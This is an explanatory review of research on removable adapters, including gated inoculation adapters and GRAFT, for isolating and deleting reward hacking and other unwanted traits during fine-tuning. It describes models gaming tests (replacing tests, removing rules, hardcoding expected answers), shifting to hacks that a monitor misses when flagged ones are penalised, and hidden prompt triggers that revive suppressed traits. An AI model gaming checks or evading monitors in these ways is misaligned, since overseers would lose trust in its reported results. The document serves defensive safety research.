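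An inoculation adapter learns whatever its training data teaches, including things the developer wants to keep. The Gemma model had never learned to follow instructions, so training the adapter on flattering answers would have taught it both flattery and instruction-following. The team therefore attached a temporary LoRA, already trained to follow instructions, while they trained the inoculation adapter. All three versions of their method then partly suppressed flattery, which none of the rival methods did.

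### Gates that turn the adapter down

The loss of wanted traits may come from training the task adapter alongside another adapter that is later removed. The task adapter may learn French partly as something that accompanies misalignment, and then show it less once the misalignment is gone. The unrelated adapters provide some evidence for this, because they reduced both wanted and unwanted traits.

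Riché and colleagues tried to reduce this dependence with gates, which adjust the frozen adapter's strength for each token:

$$\Delta(x) = B\,(g(x) \odot Ax), \qquad g(x) = \text{sigmoid}(Hx + c)$$

The sigmoid function turns each entry into a number between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry. A rank-32 adapter has 32 gates, each controlling one of its read-write pairs. The gates start half open. Training adjusts $H$ and $c$ thirty times as fast as it adjusts the task adapter, so that the gates settle before the task adapter has learned much.

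A second version also multiplies the task adapter's entries by $1 - g(x)$. When a gate is at 0.9, the frozen entry has 90% of its full strength and the matching task entry has 10%. When the developer removes the gates, every task entry has its full strength.

The first gated version preserved the wanted traits about as well as preventative steering and suppressed the unwanted traits more strongly. The second preserved the wanted traits about as well as ordinary training and suppressed the unwanted ones about as strongly as preventative steering. Its answers were less coherent than those of the other two versions, but no less coherent than those produced after ordinary training on the mixed data.

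### Prompts that bring the trait back

A trait can be absent from ordinary tests and still appear in response to a cue, as Dubiński and colleagues found with Python formatting. Inoculation prompting is prone to this because the model can learn to misbehave only when it sees something like the training instruction. Riché and colleagues looked for such hidden triggers in three of their experiments, using prompts that denied the instruction, copied its structure, reused its keywords or mentioned the training subject. One prompt was "You do not give dangerous extreme sports advice."

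After inoculation prompting, prompts of all these kinds could bring back the unwanted trait. After training with an ungated inoculation adapter, none raised it above its level in the untrained model. The first gated version had some weak triggers, and the second had several clear ones, though they were weaker than those from inoculation prompting. The gates therefore recovered some of the wanted trait but also led to more hidden triggers.

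An automated auditor then held 20 ten-turn conversations with each of several models in two of the experiments and collected the prompts that caused the most harm. These prompts did not significantly raise misalignment in models trained with ungated adapters or the first gated version. The team calls this weak evidence because another search might find prompts that do raise misalignment.

Detaching the adapter gives reason to expect fewer triggers, because users cannot reattach it with a prompt. But the task adapter may still have learned behaviour that depends on the detached one, so a developer would do well to delete the detached adapter's file rather than leave it unused. Prompts that openly ask for the unwanted trait can still elicit it. They also elicit it after training on clean data, though less strongly, which suggests that fine-tuning itself weakens the model's tendency to refuse.

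### GRAFT

An inoculation adapter needs examples of the unwanted trait before the main training begins, but in reinforcement learning the developer may not know which hacks the model will discover. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* introduces Gradient Routing Adapter Fine-Tuning (GRAFT), which trains the removable adapter during the main training. GRAFT uses the gradient routing that Cloud and colleagues proposed, and the monitor determines which adapter is trained on each attempt.

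GRAFT adds two small MLPs of equal size beside the MLP in every layer. The layer then computes

$$\text{MLP}(x) + g_R(x) + g_F(x)$$

where $g_R$ is the *retain adapter*, which the developer keeps, and $g_F$ is the *forget adapter*, which the developer deletes. Only the adapters learn. They have the form of the parallel adapters that He and colleagues described, so they aren't low-rank updates to existing matrices.

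The GRAFT team also tried LoRA, but it separated the behaviours less well. They explain this by considering two unrestricted updates to one matrix, $W_0 + \Delta_1 + \Delta_2$. The model depends only on the sum, so $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$ always have the same gradient, and any example that trains both pushes them in the same direction. Two small MLPs have their own hidden neurons and non-linear functions, so their gradients can differ. Actual LoRAs differ more than these two unrestricted updates do, because each starts with its own random $A$. Roland and colleagues found that LoRA modules worked about as well as small MLPs in GRAM, so the problem may depend on the training procedure.

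During training, the model makes several attempts at each problem with both adapters active. A monitor checks each attempt but does not affect its reward.

| Attempt | Active adapters | Adapters that learn |
|---|---|---|
| Not flagged | Both | Both |
| Flagged as a hack | Both | Forget adapter only, with its gradient doubled |
| Anchor problem | Retain adapter only | Retain adapter only |

Penalising flagged hacks would encourage the model to use hacks that the monitor misses. In GRAFT, flagged and unflagged hacks receive the same reward, so the model gains nothing by evading the monitor. The doubling serves the same purpose. An attempt changes the model about half as much when only one of two equal adapters learns from it, so without the doubling, flagged hacks would be reinforced less than unflagged ones and the monitor would indirectly act as a penalty.

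The anchor problems come from a similar kind of task that offers no opportunity to hack. Training on them prepares the retain adapter to work alone after the forget adapter is removed.

### Two adjustments to the arithmetic

Reinforcement learning of this kind compares each attempt's reward with the average of its group, then makes attempts above the average more likely and those below it less likely. GRAFT leaves flagged attempts out of the average. Suppose two flagged attempts each earn 1, and two unflagged attempts earn 1 and 0. The average of all four is 0.75, so the unflagged attempts score +0.25 and −0.75. The retain adapter learns only from these two, and their scores sum to −0.5, so training would mostly discourage the attempts it learns from. The average of the unflagged attempts alone is 0.5, which gives them scores of +0.5 and −0.5 that sum to zero.

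The second adjustment concerns Adam, the optimiser. Adam divides each change to a weight by a running estimate of that weight's usual gradient size. If routing doubles all of a weight's gradients from 0.1 to 0.2, the estimate also doubles, and the size of the step stays the same. Adam would therefore cancel much of the effect of masking and doubling. GRAFT estimates the usual size from the gradients before routing:

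$$m \leftarrow \beta_1 m + (1-\beta_1)\,g, \qquad v \leftarrow \beta_2 v + (1-\beta_2)\,\bar g^2$$

Here $g$ is the gradient after routing, $\bar g$ is the gradient before routing, and the constants $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ determine how slowly the averages change. The step is proportional to $m/\sqrt{v}$. In the example, $\sqrt v$ stays near 0.1 while $m$ approaches 0.2, so the step doubles as intended.

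### A number game with editable tests

The GRAFT team tested the method on Qwen3-8B with a game in which the model has to reach a target number by arithmetic, using each given number once, such as reaching 98 by adding 44, 19 and 35. The model returns two files, its solution and a test that checks it, and earns the reward if the solution passes the test. It can therefore cheat by replacing the test with one that always passes, removing the rule about using each number once, or swapping in an easier problem. The monitor catches every replaced test but misses the other hacks.

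Before reinforcement learning, the team gave the model some supervised training that included hacks, after which it hacked on 4.7% of attempts. After reinforcement learning without any safeguard, it replaced the test on most attempts. With a penalty on flagged attempts, it stopped replacing the test entirely, but on about 26% of attempts it removed the rule about using each number once, which the monitor never flagged.

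With GRAFT, the model hacked on up to 38% of attempts while both adapters were active. After the team deleted the forget adapter, the rate averaged 1.6% over eight training runs. The model also got better at the game. On a version with no opportunity to hack, the team reports a gain of roughly 16 percentage points over the starting model, although the scores in one of its tables, 60.2% and 79.2%, imply a gain of 19 points.

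Inoculation prompting and preventative steering reduced hacking less than GRAFT did and led to worse play. But inoculation prompting did as well as GRAFT when only half the problems allowed hacks. In that version, the model could still learn to play from the other half, even if it hacked whenever it could.

### Deleting one of two ordinarily trained adapters

To test whether GRAFT's result came merely from splitting the new weights into two parts and deleting one, the team trained the same two adapters without routing. Both adapters learned from every attempt, whatever the monitor found, and the team again deleted one after training. The resulting model played the game as well as the GRAFT model but still hacked on roughly 22% of attempts.

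The adapters had the same size and position in both experiments, so the difference in results came from the rule that decides which adapter learns from a flagged attempt. Using separate parameters was not enough to separate the behaviours. In the toy model, two weights that always receive the same updates each end at 0.5, so deleting one leaves half of whatever they learned, wanted or unwanted.

The team saw the same contrast when it tried the trained models on two sets of programming problems, again with tests the models could edit. The hacking rates below are sums of the team's separate counts for each kind of hack.

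| Model | Hacking, HumanEval | Hacking, LeetCode | Task score, HumanEval | Task score, LeetCode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 1.4% | 11.5% | 60.5 | 28.7 |
| Reward penalty | 7.4% | 39.3% | 70.7 | 25.5 |
| No routing, one adapter deleted | 3.0% | 24.5% | 72.5 | 29.0 |
| GRAFT, both adapters active | 8.7% | 39.6% | 67.0 | 27.2 |
| GRAFT, forget adapter deleted | 1.2% | 9.9% | 68.9 | 31.3 |
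| Anchor problems only | 0.7% | 8.8% | 75.1 | 46.4 |

On LeetCode, the GRAFT model with both adapters often wrote the visible test's expected answers into its solution. That hack isn't possible in the number game, so the forget adapter had learned something broader than replacing tests. Deleting the adapter brought hacking back to about the starting rate. Training on the anchor problems alone gave the best scores on LeetCode because those problems also came from LeetCode. That training helped only slightly in the number game.

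The wider effect depended on the problem's format. In four of five variants that looked less like the training data, keeping both adapters active changed the hacking rate by at most about two points. In those variants, deleting the forget adapter lowered the task score by 3 to 7 points, so it had also learned something useful.

### Six small tasks

The team then trained SmolLM2-135M, a much smaller model, on six artificial tasks. In one of them, the model answers questions such as what colour a banana is. The reward is 1 for the right answer plus 0.1 for each use of "indeed", "actually", "exactly" or "quite". The monitor catches all four of these words except "indeed". The model used "indeed" and "actually" a lot with no safeguard, and used "indeed" consistently with a penalty for flagged answers.

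Across the six tasks, penalising or discarding flagged answers produced high rates of undetectable hacks. Training two adapters without routing taught the model both detectable and undetectable hacks, and deleting one adapter didn't remove them. GRAFT had the lowest average hacking rate of all the methods and improved on the original model's task scores, though its scores were often lower than those from penalising flagged answers.

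GRAFT did involve a penalty in these main runs. The team had trouble designing separate anchor problems for such simple tasks, so they used the tasks themselves and penalised flagged answers in the anchor training. This put some pressure on the retain adapter to avoid the monitor, although there were only 128 anchor answers for every 512 others. In other runs, the anchor problems were prompts that offered no opportunity to hack. GRAFT then showed no hacking after deletion and still improved at the tasks, but the team couldn't rule out that the improvement came from the anchor problems. Without anchor training, the task score fell almost to zero in two of the six tasks, but leaving out the anchor problems made no significant difference in the number game.

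The team also made the monitor miss detectable hacks at random. Even when the monitor caught only a tenth of them, GRAFT often reduced hacking substantially. The GRAFT model hacked less than the model with a reward penalty at every detection rate.

### Qwen3-32B with one hack in five labelled

The largest experiment used supervised training on records of other models solving programming tasks at the command line. Half of the records contained reward hacking. The team labelled a random fifth of these and used them to train only the forget adapter. Nearly all the unlabelled records trained both adapters, though about 44% of them contained hacks. The team used a random 1% of the unlabelled records for anchor training.

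Each model attempted 99 new tasks, with and without a prompt that told it to look for ways around the grading. With this prompt, the untrained Qwen3-32B hacked on about 30% of tasks, and so did a model trained only on honest records. When two adapters were trained without routing and one was then deleted, the model hacked on about 80%. The GRAFT model hacked on none of the tasks and solved about as many honestly as the model trained only on honest records.

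The gap between 80% and zero is strong evidence that routing mattered, even though each method had only one training run. The true rate could still be above zero, since a 1% rate would produce no hacks in 99 tasks more than a third of the time.

Without the prompt, the comparison provides little evidence about routing, because most of the methods, including the two adapters without routing, hacked on fewer than about 5% of tasks. Those two adapters also solved more tasks than GRAFT. Training on hacks had made that model much more likely to hack when asked, but it seldom hacked otherwise.

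GRAFT also hacked less than a model that had never seen a hack in its fine-tuning data, which is curious because removing everything learned from hacks should leave a rate of about 30%, not zero. The retain adapter may have learned to oppose hacking. The honest records required honest solutions even while the forget adapter pushed the model towards hacks, and the retain adapter could have helped to produce them by pushing the other way. In the toy model, if $f$ is 1.2 and the target is 1, training moves $t$ to −0.2, and $t$ stays there after $f$ is removed.

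Nobody has tested this explanation. If it is right, the hacks have also shaped the adapter that remains, so deleting the forget adapter does not simply undo their effect. The GRAFT team notes that a model that won't look for loopholes even when asked is failing to follow instructions, which may be undesirable when the user is checking a test for flaws.

### Three explanations for the undetected hacks

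*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* proposes three mechanisms to explain why the retain adapter learns so little from unflagged hacks, even though these hacks still earn full reward and train both adapters.

One possible explanation is that once the model can earn full reward by replacing the test, which is a detected hack, it gains little by finding others. This fits the number game, where undetectable hacks never became common. It can't explain the 32-billion-parameter experiment, in which the model learned from a fixed set of records and did no exploring. It also can't explain the small tasks in which the model with both adapters kept producing undetectable hacks throughout training.

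The forget adapter may also work like an inoculation adapter. If what it learns from flagged hacks also makes unflagged hacks likely, training on the unflagged ones changes the retain adapter only slightly. GRAFT did better than an inoculation adapter that was trained on the labelled hacks and then frozen. The team concludes that inoculation by a fixed adapter doesn't fully explain GRAFT's results, though this comparison also rests on one run of each method.

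The remaining possibility is absorption, which Cloud and colleagues proposed for virology and similar subjects. The forget adapter already has features related to hacking, so an unflagged hack may strengthen those features instead of creating new ones in the retain adapter. Shilov and colleagues found larger updates in the designated weights of their bilingual model. The GRAFT team looked for a similar difference in their small tasks but found no strong separation, so the evidence for absorption here is weak.

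One way to distinguish inoculation from absorption would be to freeze the finished forget adapter from a GRAFT run and train a new retain adapter beside it. A frozen adapter can make hacks less surprising but cannot absorb anything further. If the model hacked as little with the new retain adapter as with the original, inoculation would be enough to explain the result.

### When the separation fails

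GRAFT sometimes deletes useful skills. Unflagged attempts train both adapters, so the forget adapter can learn part of the honest task, and that part is lost when the developer deletes the adapter. This is probably one reason GRAFT often did worse on the task than a reward penalty did. Inoculation adapters lose wanted traits in a different way, since they stay frozen and cannot learn from the task data.

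Routing also fails when the model stops attempting the task. In a variant of the sorting task, the model could earn a reward on some prompts by copying the list unsorted, with only a subtle clue to which prompts those were. It learned to copy every list. Routing only affects where the model stores what it learns from its attempts, and here the model was no longer trying to sort. A reward penalty did slightly better because it gave the model an incentive to sort.

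GRAFT can also leave the hacks in place if what the forget adapter learns from detected hacks doesn't carry over to undetected ones. In the addition task, the monitor originally caught answers containing "indeed" and missed those with only the other three words. When the team reversed this, the GRAFT model hacked about 60% of the time after the forget adapter was deleted. About four-fifths of the hacks at the start of training used "indeed", so the reversed monitor missed most of them. But this can't be the full reason, because the monitor in the coloured-objects task missed a similar share of early hacks, and GRAFT worked there.

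A developer would struggle to notice this failure, since the remaining hacks are the ones the monitor misses. The reinforcement-learning experiments used simple monitors with known blind spots, so the team could count the hacks they missed. The team did not test language models as monitors, and their mistakes may be harder to predict. In the 32-billion-parameter experiment, the labelled hacks were a random sample. As with the missing labels in GRAM, a real monitor's errors would probably be less random.
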